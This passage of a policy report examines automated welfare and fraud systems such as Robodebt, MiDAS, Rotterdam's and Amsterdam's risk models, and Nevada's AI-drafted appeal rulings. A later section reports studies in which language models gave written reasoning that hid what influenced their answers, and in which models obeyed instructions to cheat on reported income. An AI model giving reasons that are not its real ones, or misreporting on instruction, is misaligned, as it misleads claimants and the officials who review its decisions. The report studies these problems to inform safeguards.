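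The state agreed to a $20 million settlement three months later. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, and payments were due by the end of March, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims in Bauserman v. State* (2024). Payments averaged about $6,700 for each of the roughly 3,000 people involved, and Carr notes that they would get back more than the agency had falsely claimed they owed.

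But if MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, as Carr estimates, only one in 13 shared in the settlement. Even if the true number is half that, the great majority were left out. A strict time limit probably explains part of the gap. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people had to file a claim within six months of first losing property. Karl Williams, who had sued alongside Bauserman, missed the deadline and lost his claim.

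### Claims against the software companies

The claimants in the Cahoo case also sued three companies in federal court: FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS; CSG Government Solutions, which helped plan it; and SAS Institute. This was harder than suing the state. The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so the claimants had to show that the companies had acted on the state's behalf. They also had to show that the companies themselves had contributed to the false accusations.

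There was some evidence of this, at least against CSG, which had recommended income spreading. But the agency adopted the recommendation and supplied the software's decision rules. No court is known to have ordered any of the three companies to pay damages. The $20 million came from the state, so the public paid for both the system and the partial compensation for the harm it caused.

### Fast flat payments or slow individual ones

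A government compensating a large group can pay everyone the same amount or assess each person's losses. Suppose a faulty system costs 900 people $1,000 each and another 100, who lost a home or a job, $30,000 each. Their losses total $3.9 million.

If the government divides $3.9 million equally, it can quickly pay everyone $3,900, but most people get almost four times what they lost, while those who were hurt the most get 13% of their losses. If it assesses everyone at a cost of $2,000 a case, each person gets the right amount, but the total rises to $5.9 million and everyone has to wait. Letting people choose between a flat $1,500 and an assessment can cost less than assessing everyone. If only the 100 people with large losses ask for an assessment, the total is $4.55 million and everyone is fully compensated.

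Australia's second settlement offers this kind of choice, but people don't always choose according to what they lost. Someone with a serious claim may take the fixed payment of A$1,750 because they are behind on the rent or have no medical records. Beach gave a lack of evidence as one reason a person might prefer the fixed payment.

Dutch parents don't have to make that choice, because they can keep the €30,000 and still claim more damages. This may help explain why most of them choose the slower route while most Australians seem to prefer the faster one. A family that already has €30,000 can wait more easily, and the wait for SGH is also supposed to be months rather than years. But letting people claim twice creates more cases to assess, which is one reason the Dutch operation is still unfinished.

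A flat payment also needs a cheap and reliable way to tell who qualifies. The Australian government could identify most of its victims from its own records, which showed which debts it had calculated by averaging income and who had paid. The Dutch ministry had to judge whether officials had treated each parent unfairly, which is hard to do quickly. At €30,000 per payment, even a small proportion of wrong decisions is expensive, and people with doubtful cases have more reason to apply.

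A government with good records could combine the two approaches by automatically sending everyone a modest sum and deducting it from any individual award later. Nobody would have to register for the first payment or give up a larger claim to get it. Australia paid people without registration in 2022, so it could probably have done much of this again in 2026. But with A$475 million to share among the whole class, the automatic payment would have had to be well below A$1,750.

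## Would a more accurate model or a human reviewer have prevented the harm?

Compensation comes too late to prevent an eviction or a breakdown, so reformers usually want to stop false accusations before they happen. Most propose a more accurate and less biased model, or an official who checks each result before it takes effect. The best evidence on better models comes from Rotterdam and Amsterdam. Both cities used machine learning to look for problems with welfare claims, and both gave journalists unusual access to the software.

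### Who scored high in Rotterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city investigated an average of about 1,000 of them a year, chosen with the help of a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. Some only had to show bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes who reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining Rotterdam's system. It got the source code, the list of inputs and the city's performance evaluations through public records requests, and the city handed over the trained model after long negotiations. None of the dozens of other cities the journalists contacted gave them as much. Rotterdam refused to release the training data because of privacy concerns, but it sent charts summarising the data, and the journalists found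 individual records, without names, in the charts' source code. The city said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the records. They decided to do so only after publication.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status and caseworkers' opinions of a person, even comments on their appearance. About 20 concerned language. The software ran each person's data through 500 decision trees, which are short chains of questions. Each tree corrected some of the errors of the ones before it, and the software combined the results into a score between 0 and 1.

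To find out what raised a score, the journalists made two copies of the data. They listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, left everything else unchanged, and scored both. They did the same for other characteristics and also invented profiles that combined several. They counted a score as high if it fell within the range of the top tenth of scores in the training data.

| Person | Compared with | Times as likely to score high |
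|---|---|---|
| Woman | Man | 1.25 |
| Person with poor Dutch | Person with good Dutch | 2.2 |
| Person with money problems | Person without them | More than 2 |
| Mother with money problems | Man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mother | Single Dutch man | More than 5 |

The figure for money problems comes from comparing real groups, so other differences between the groups may explain part of it. Youth mattered more than any other characteristic. When the journalists changed everyone's data to describe a 28-year-old mother with money problems, more than 28% scored high.

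The model had little basis for judging young people. About 880 of the training cases should have been people under 27, but only 52 were. Many of the cases came from anonymous tips or investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood, so the model could have learned whom the city used to suspect.

It was not very accurate either. The city calculated that it was 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. Random checks had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" refers to the share of checks that found a breach, roughly 32 of every 100 people selected had broken a rule and the other 68 had done nothing wrong.

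Lighthouse Reports did not have the outcomes of the investigations, so it could show whom the model flagged, but not whether young people or mothers broke the rules more often than others. Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, and conceded that no such model could be entirely free of bias. It also defended the purpose of the checks, saying that the sooner the city notices a change in someone's circumstances, the less that person has to repay.

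### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid this kind of bias. The model screened new welfare applications and flagged those an investigator should examine. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find wrongdoing in a higher proportion of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

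The designers used only 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. They chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. They also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which persuaded them to drop some inputs but still opposed the project. The council argued in March 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

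The first version was biased even without the sensitive inputs. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, according to a separate analysis by Lighthouse Reports. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

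The city then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. It gave applications that had deserved investigation more weight if they came from people with a Western nationality and less if they came from anyone else. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data, and the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the new version was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

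In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the improvement disappeared. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was also biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men and Dutch citizens more often than other applicants.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging an application was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it's less clear why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal could have been chance, because there were so few applications.

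Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot that November. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The team had wanted about another year to improve it. By then the city had spent roughly €535,000, including €35,000 for a review by Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a government website where agencies describe their software, still states that the model is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, although the pilot contradicted this.

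Amsterdam tested its system on a small scale and stopped when the results were bad, which the Australian, Dutch and Michigan agencies had failed to do. But it then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased. It has promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

### Why equalising one error rate can unbalance another

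Amsterdam had to decide what a fair model would be. It chose to equalise the proportion of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports published enough percentages for the first version of the model to work out what happened to every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved investigation | 470 | 597 |
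| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first two percentages, because those with sound applications were far more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants with sound applications. But it looks unfair to Dutch applicants on the last percentage, because flags against them were more often wrong.

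The conflict arises because the groups had different proportions of applications that deserved investigation. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, with 100 faulty applications in group A and 200 in group B. A model catches half of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

In group A, it rightly flags 50 people and wrongly flags 90, so 64% of the flags are wrong. In group B, it rightly flags 100 and wrongly flags 80, so 44% are wrong. People with sound applications are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, but an investigator who opens a flagged file from group A is more likely to be investigating someone whose application is sound.

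To bring group A's 64% down to 44% while still catching 50 faulty applications, the model would have to wrongly flag only 40 people instead of 90. That is 4.4% of group A's sound applications, compared with 10% of group B's, so innocent people in group B would face more than twice the risk of being flagged. The city could make both percentages equal across the groups by catching only about 44 of group B's 200 faulty applications instead of 100, but it would then miss many more faulty applications in group B than in group A, and it would have to choose between these inequalities unless the model made no mistakes.

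Amsterdam's reweighting narrowed the gap the city cared about but widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the first version was already more likely to flag wrongly. The city told the journalists that it had not checked for bias against people with children.

The measured differences between groups may be wrong. The model learned from past investigations, and the city admitted that labelling an application as worth investigating was partly subjective. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, a model could satisfy a definition of fairness and still reproduce their prejudice.

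### Discrimination with three simple rules

The Dutch agency that pays student grants, DUO, discriminated without any machine learning. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and between 2012 and 2023 DUO used a risk profile to find those who might be lying about where they lived. The criteria were type of education, age and distance to the parents' address. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, the profile's developers relied on experience and "common sense".

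All three criteria correlated with ethnic background, so the profile disproportionately rated students with a non-European migration background as high-risk. It also gave vocational students higher risk scores than university students. Amnesty International considers this discrimination by social class, because people with vocational qualifications tend to have lower incomes and worse health.

It was reasonable for DUO to consider how far students lived from their parents, because a student who claims to have moved out to a nearby address has an obvious opportunity to cheat. But DUO never tested whether the profile worked or whom it affected, and it did not properly investigate warnings from its own staff and from students' lawyers. Anyone could have understood the criteria, but students and their lawyers didn't have enough information about the system to challenge it.

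The education minister suspended the system in June 2023. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That November, it announced that it would reverse the decisions based on the system and repay the students. It did not explicitly admit to discriminating by social class, and it still planned to introduce a new risk-based system.

### The Dutch commission's call to stop

In May 2026, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission set up partly because of the childcare benefits scandal, published *Principes voor profilering*. It urged the government to end its current and planned use of data to profile citizens, and to check people at random or check everyone instead. The commission argued that choosing people by profile is a political decision that agencies present as a technical one, and that agencies often have no evidence that it works better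 than random checks.

NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described this as a call for a temporary halt until safeguards were in place. The commission's own wording is stronger, though the commission also sets conditions in case the government continues. An agency would have to show that profiling is necessary and proportionate and does not discriminate, and a central regulator would examine the system before use. The regulator would also look for people whom several agencies keep selecting, a pattern no single agency can see. According to Cursor's *State Commission*, the commission's final report in June again called for an end to methods like DUO's.

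The government has not accepted the advice. On 10 June, the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, told parliament that the cabinet took the warnings extremely seriously and was already acting to reduce the risks, but that it was too early to promise to adopt every recommendation (transcript in Tweede Kamer, *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*). A month later, he wrote that the cabinet would reply when it responded to the commission's final report (Heerma 2026, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*).

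In Rotterdam, a thousand random checks would find about 210 breaches of the rules, while a thousand checks chosen by the model would find about 315. Random checks would miss those 105 extra breaches, many of them honest mistakes, but they would not single out young mothers and people with poor Dutch. That seems a fair trade if the sums are small. Checking everyone also treats people equally, but it can be very intrusive. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of every welfare applicant.

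### When a human reviewer helps

Michigan put staff back in charge of fraud decisions in August 2015. But involving a person had not been enough to prevent errors in older cases. When the state reviewed those cases, it also reversed 44% of the findings it had referred to an investigator. The investigators followed the same rules as the software, so they could repeat its mistakes.

The reviews were also a form of human review, and a much more effective one. Employees of the same agency reversed most of the findings they re-examined because they had a better standard of proof and new evidence. They could no longer rely on average wages, so they asked employers for weekly figures. They also tried to reach claimants.

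Australia's experience was similar. Before Robodebt, compliance officers had to get evidence from the employer. The government restored a manual step in 2017, but it didn't require that evidence, and the department kept relying on averaged income. Deanna Amato's debt fell to almost nothing once the department asked for her records.

People often worry that reviewers will trust a computer too much, a tendency called automation bias. Amsterdam planned to train its staff against it and to have one employee check each flag, another investigate and a third decide. Officials at the Dutch benefits office never saw the risk score, so they could not defer to it, but they still had to apply a harsh rule.

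Reviewers can also add their own prejudices. At DUO, caseworkers chose which students to visit using extra criteria, such as whether a student lived alone and how much floor space each resident had. They disproportionately chose students with a non-European migration background, so human review probably made the discrimination worse.

Human review therefore worked when officials had to find evidence the software lacked, and when the rules required them to drop a case they could not prove. It also has to happen before the agency takes any money. These conditions make it slow, which was one reason the Australian government wanted to do without it.

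### False accusations and missed fraud

An agency can also do harm by checking too little. During the pandemic, Michigan lost up to about $8.5 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims while some of its fraud checks were off. The upper figure is roughly 200 times what the state paid in refunds and the class action settlement over MiDAS combined.

The two sums measure different kinds of harm. Taxpayers shared the pandemic losses, while the false accusations harmed individual families, and the refunds and settlement never fully compensated them. But the losses show that an agency can't protect innocent people simply by giving up on checks. Politicians also come under pressure to bring in harsh rules when fraud becomes a public scandal, as they did in the Netherlands after the Bulgarian fraud.

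The choice depends partly on where an agency sets the threshold for suspicion. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model gives these results:

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 450 | 50 | 1,900 |
| Middle | 350 | 150 | 475 |
| High | 200 | 300 | 95 |

Raising the threshold from low to middle spares 1,425 honest people from being flagged but misses another 100 frauds. If each fraud costs $5,000, the agency loses $500,000, or about $350 for every honest person spared. That would be excellent value if a flag led to a seized tax refund and a fourfold penalty, but poor value if it led only to a ten-minute phone call.

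So the right threshold depends on what the agency does to the people it flags. It can reasonably flag many people if it only asks them questions, but hardly anyone if it punishes them immediately. A better model makes the choice easier, because it might catch 450 frauds while flagging only 475 honest people. But more than half of the people it flagged would still be honest.

The timing and type of check matter too. An identity check before the first payment may catch someone who claims benefits under a stolen name. Averaging a worker's wages over a quarter would not reveal the theft, so the pandemic losses are not a reason to bring back MiDAS's old rules.

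### Which scandals a better model could have prevented

A better model could not have prevented Robodebt. The same yearly income can come from steady pay or from six months' work, and no model can determine which from the total alone. A model could have estimated the pattern, but the law required evidence of what the person had earned. A better model might have helped the department choose which files to investigate, but the department had planned to collect the debts without investigating them.

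In Michigan, weekly wage records would have prevented the errors that came from averaging. But many of the accused had been overpaid without intending fraud. A perfect model for detecting overpayments would have flagged them all, and under its rules the agency would still have treated a missing reply as proof of fraud.

Only the Dutch childcare scandal involved a trained model, so it is the only one of the three in which a better model could have spared a substantial number of people. But the model had selected fewer than a quarter of the recognised victims, and the all-or-nothing rule would still have applied even if the model had flagged only real mistakes.

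A human reviewer who had to obtain evidence would have stopped most of the false debts in Australia and most of the unsupported fraud findings in Michigan, but both agencies would have had to pursue far fewer people. Human reviewers already handled the Dutch parents' cases, so changing the rule would have helped most of these families more than adding another official.

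## What changes when more capable AI makes the judgment?

None of the systems in the three scandals could understand a letter from the person being accused. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text, can read the letter, compare it with the law and draft a ruling. An AI agent can also take a series of steps on its own, such as requesting a missing record and deciding what to do with it.

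Some of the most disputed government systems of 2025 and 2026 still run on fixed rules. These systems are good evidence of what happens when software takes over a delicate judgment, but weaker evidence about language models.

### Aged-care assessors who cannot disagree

An older Australian who wants government-funded help at home first sees an assessor, who asks about their health, mobility and circumstances. Since November 2025 the assessor has had to enter the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, where an algorithm assigns a level of funding. Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the assessor can't change the result.

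The department responsible says the tool isn't AI, according to HelloCare (2025), and the national auditor's report, ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, describes a rules-based algorithm. But the tool's task is harder than that of Robodebt's software, because how much help a frail person needs is a matter of judgment, while payslips could establish what someone had earned.

Official guidance from May 2025 still let assessors adjust the tool's results, and the tool was designed with buttons for doing so. But according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided before the May 2024 budget, a year earlier, to remove this override.

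By early June 2026 people had asked for 989 reviews under the new system, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The department had finalised 606. It upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59% of the two groups combined. Another 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. These are small numbers for a system that handles more than 200,000 assessments a year, and the people who ask for a review may have the strongest cases.

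EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that on 26 October the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Simple rules can be as opaque as a neural network if the agency doesn't explain them. The department had published information about the funding algorithm three weeks earlier, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result.

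The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials in 2023, but those used an earlier version of the tool under earlier legislation. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that the tool combines 11 assessments, each with its own error rate. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people (0.95 to the power of 11). Many of those errors would be too small to affect anyone's funding, but nobody can tell how many without comparing the results with what people turn out to need.

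The department's best argument for not letting assessors overrule the tool is consistency. Money for aged care is limited, and if every assessor uses their own judgment, two people with the same needs may get different amounts. That is a good reason to give assessors a common starting point, but the department could still let them depart from it. If they had to write down why they did, the department would also learn where the tool goes wrong.

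The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials replace a clinically inappropriate result. The department has so far offered a narrower route for complex cases. An opposition bill to restore the override passed the Senate and then stalled, according to Aged Care Insite.

### A formula for disability support

The government plans a similar change for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which supports about 800,000 people. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported that a computer program would generate people's funding plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, replies in its *Update on the new way of planning for the NDIS* that trained staff, not automated systems, will continue to approve plans. Both statements can be true, because an official may have to approve a plan without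 being free to change it.

Under the new method, an assessor will record a person's support needs, and a formula set out in legal rules will turn them into a total budget. A person who disagrees can still go to the tribunal. *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) explains that the tribunal can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs, order a new assessment, and check that officials applied the formula correctly. The tribunal will no longer review the individual supports in a plan.

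A bad budget formula that is written into law could be harder to challenge than Robodebt was. The Australian government lost the Amato case because no law allowed it to treat an average as proof of a debt. With a legislated formula, officials could follow the law correctly and still give people with an unusual condition too little help. The tribunal could correct the description of someone's needs, but it would have to apply the same formula to the new description.

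Critics also doubt the assessment itself. *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) cites an anonymous tip and an independent researcher's Senate submission claiming that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the planned tool. The government calls the tool the gold standard. After a public consultation, the government delayed the change until 1 April 2027 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *NDIS Rules public consultation on new framework planning*), so the effect on people's budgets is still a prediction.

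Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, found that the May draft of the bill behind the wider reforms would let the head of the agency use computers for decisions that involve discretion or an evaluative judgment. They knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. They argue that software can safely check whether a name is on a list, but that exercising discretion is a different kind of task. Their criticism of the draft may not apply to the Act that Parliament passed in August.

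Software can also take away discretion that the law has granted. In 2022 Parliament gave officials more freedom to decide whether to stop a jobseeker's payment, but nobody updated the computer system. It went on cancelling payments for over two years without officials making that decision, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

### Nevada's five-minute rulings

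Nevada uses a language model at the appeal stage, where a person is supposed to catch mistakes made earlier. During the pandemic, the state's unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000, which left a huge backlog of appeals. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that the state worked with Google on a tool that they say makes the process four times quicker.

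In Nevada, a state employee called a referee still holds the hearing. The AI tool then reviews the evidence, looks up relevant law and drafts a ruling for the referee to approve. Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* explains that Nevada used an existing model instead of training a new one, and gave it a database of state unemployment law and past appeals to search, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation.

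The tool was harder to build than the state expected. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The head of the state's employment agency said the agency had fixed both problems. By March 2026 the agency was preparing to introduce the $2.6 million tool within weeks. A later opinion piece in the same outlet, *Wrong answers, faster*, said the tool was in use and claimants could not opt out.

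The tool takes about five minutes to draft a ruling, and the referee needs another 10 to 30 minutes to check it. Without the tool, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. So the state may save a lot of time on complicated cases but little or none on simple ones. It can save more only if referees check less. One sceptical state senator expects them to do that as they get used to the tool.

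The contract requires at least 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. At exactly 90%, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught 80 of them, they would send out 20 wrong rulings, but if they stopped reading closely and caught only 40, they would send out 60. Referees also make mistakes without AI, and Nevada would need to know how many to tell whether the tool makes things better or worse. Because state workers decide what counts as correct, the 90% test can't detect an error that they make themselves. Michigan's staff, for example, would probably have marked MiDAS correct when it treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud.

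Claimants benefit if the rulings are sound. Referees have up to 30 days to issue a decision, which is a long wait for someone with no wages.

### Approving and refusing medical care

In January 2026 the US government began WISeR, a trial in six states that uses AI to screen requests for some treatments under Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the trial, chose private companies to review requests for treatments such as certain knee operations and nerve-stimulator implants. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, but only a licensed clinician can refuse a request.

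That payment gives the companies a reason to refuse care, just as the promised savings gave Australian officials a reason to keep Robodebt going. The clinician is a safeguard only if they have time to examine the patient's records and nothing to lose by disagreeing with the software.

Private insurers that run publicly funded Medicare plans began automating earlier. In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the share of requests for post-hospital care that UnitedHealthcare refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that software caused the increase.

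KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of these Medicare plans' refusals in 2023, and that 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures cover refusals with and without AI, but an insurer that automates its refusals can still expect nearly nine in ten to go unchallenged.

### Reasons that are not the real ones

Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt. A language model can produce a clear page of reasons for any decision, but those reasons may not be what led to the decision. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer.

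Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still leave out what influenced the answer.

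The problem appears much smaller without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. If a model answers yes to both and argues for each answer, it must be making up at least one argument. They found a consistent pattern of this kind in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

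Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither involved a benefit claim. But the same problem could affect one. A model might side with an employer partly because the employer writes better English than the claimant, then justify the decision by citing attendance records. If the claimant shows that the records are wrong, the model may find another reason for the same result.

People also invent reasons for decisions they have made on instinct. A judge reviewing a decision can still check whether the evidence supports the stated reasons, whether a person or an AI wrote them. This check would have been enough to expose Robodebt. It is less useful for detecting prejudice, because a prejudiced decision-maker can give reasons that are good enough in any single case.

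Researchers can test a model in a way they can't test a caseworker, by changing one fact in thousands of files and running the model again, as journalists did with Rotterdam's. But the agency has to give somebody access to the model, and a claimant with only one file can't do this test alone.

### One model, the same mistake everywhere

When different caseworkers handle a person's claims, one may notice what another missed. That is less likely if agencies all use the same model, or models with the same weaknesses.

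*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them. An agency that buys a second model to check the first may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

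Suppose three agencies each wrongly refuse 5% of eligible applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will refuse about 12 or 13 of every 100,000 eligible people who apply to all three. If they use one model that makes the same mistake about the same people, all three will refuse 5,000. Each agency's error rate is still 5%, so none would notice anything unusual in its own figures.

It is still a prediction that a language model used in welfare could fail a whole group of people, but Australia's aged-care tool has already shown how one system can do so. It repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease, which can progress very fast, needed help. In June 2026 the government announced a priority route for everyone with the disease. A shared error is easier to spot and correct than many different ones, if someone collects the complaints and the agency is willing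 to act on them.

### When accusations cost almost nothing

Even before language models, accusing people cost government agencies little. Brennan and colleagues describe how the Australian tax office sent up to 200,000 automated letters about old tax debts without explaining how the debts had arisen, and later apologised. But recipients could see that these were form letters. A language model could cheaply write each person a different letter, citing their own records and the relevant law. People would find such a letter much more convincing, whether or not it was correct.

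Lower costs also change which cases an agency pursues. Suppose each file has a 10% chance of containing a debt. If an official's check costs $300, it makes financial sense only when the likely debt is above $3,000. If an AI agent can do the check for $3, that threshold falls to $30, a sum hardly anyone will spend days contesting.

A much more accurate system can still do more harm if it covers many more files. If officials review 20,000 files a year and wrongly accuse 5% of the people, they harm 1,000 people. A system that reviews 800,000 files and wrongly accuses only 1% harms 8,000. Robodebt's caseload grew by about that much in a single year, without any AI.

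Services Australia has since used machine learning in its work on debt and fraud. Such a model can reproduce earlier suspicions, as the Dutch model did. How many people are harmed will depend mostly on whether the agency still has to find evidence before it demands money.

### Who would refuse?

Staff objections did not stop Robodebt, but employees like Colleen Taylor left a written record that later helped investigators. An agency that hands whole cases to AI agents would have fewer employees who see the files and can tell when something is wrong.

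The aged-care system still uses assessors but has taken away their power to act on what they see. They can complain, and frontline workers have, but they must submit results they disagree with.

Whether an AI system would object in place of human staff depends on how its developer trained it and what the agency tells it to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people and language models reported die rolls or taxable income on someone else's behalf. The models were far more likely than the people to obey an instruction to cheat outright. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it, but an agency that wants a certain result is unlikely to forbid it.

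An official who raises a false debt rarely gets an instruction as blunt as "cheat", so the experiment may exaggerate the difference. Most Australian officials kept following a procedure that their department had told them was lawful. A model could object more effectively than most employees if its developer trained it to point out legal problems and it sent its concerns to somebody outside the agency. It would see every file, whereas Taylor saw only a few, and it has no career to protect. But the agency would have to let it report, and Robodebt's managers didn't even want PwC's report in writing.

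### What capable AI could put right

The case for better AI is strongest where the old software couldn't read what people submitted. MiDAS could not process Nathan Gazza's faxed form and did not use what claimants wrote in their own words. A language model could have read both and identified that the claimant was describing a mistake.

A capable model would probably also have recognised that averaging doesn't prove what someone earned. But government lawyers pointed this out in 2014, before the scheme began, and it went ahead anyway. Another warning, even a clear one, might have made little difference.

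AI could have helped more by making it cheap to collect employers' records, which the department had stopped doing. An AI agent could write to an employer, read a photographed payslip, work out the earnings for each fortnight and ask an official about any discrepancies. Records like these reduced Deanna Amato's debt to almost nothing. If AI can do that work reliably for a few dollars a case, an agency loses its main excuse for guessing what people earned.

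Keeping existing systems also carries risk. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit which estimated that the software that calculates Australian pensions underpaid A$1.33 billion and overpaid A$3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. AI that looks for overpayments could also look for underpayments if the agency instructs it to.

AI may also help people argue their side. The British government and the charity Citizens Advice tested an assistant called Caddy, which drafts answers for advisers helping people with problems such as benefits and debt. A supervisor approves each answer before the adviser uses it. The government reported in 2025 that supervisors approved about 80% of the drafts unchanged and that advisers could answer clients in half the time. *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, by Chien and Kim, describes a trial that gave American legal aid workers access to AI tools, in which 90%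 of participants said they became more productive. These results are encouraging, but they measure speed and people's own impressions, not whether more clients won their cases.

Cheaper help could still change who appeals. If AI cuts the cost of an appeal from $800 to $100 by explaining the notice, sorting the documents and drafting the letter, someone with a 60% chance of winning has reason to contest any debt above about $167, rather than only debts above about $1,333. An agency could no longer rely on the cost of appealing to make people pay a wrong debt of a few hundred dollars.

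AI can't help someone who never receives the notice, and it can't recreate a payslip from an employer that has closed. It can also give wrong advice, which is most dangerous for people who can't afford to have it checked. If many more people appeal, tribunals will need more staff or will be tempted to copy Nevada by having AI draft rulings. When claimants also use AI to write their appeals, the referee may be the only person who reads either document.

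## Which safeguards would have stopped these failures, and are they now required?

Almost any of the usual safeguards would have stopped Robodebt or shortened it. Fewer would have worked in Michigan, and hardly any would have protected Dutch parents before October 2019, because the country's highest court for benefit disputes upheld the rule that ruined them. Checking a random sample of decisions, including those nobody has appealed, is the most useful safeguard and one of the cheapest, but none of the laws described below requires it for accusations of debt or fraud.

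### Legal advice before launch

Government lawyers advised in November 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, four months before a Cabinet committee approved Robodebt. If the government had been required to publish that advice, ministers would have had to ask parliament for new rules or give up the plan, and nobody would have received a false debt. Publication would have cost almost nothing because the lawyers had already done the work. However, officials who expect opponents to read legal advice may ask for a vaguer opinion, or ask by telephone to avoid a written record.

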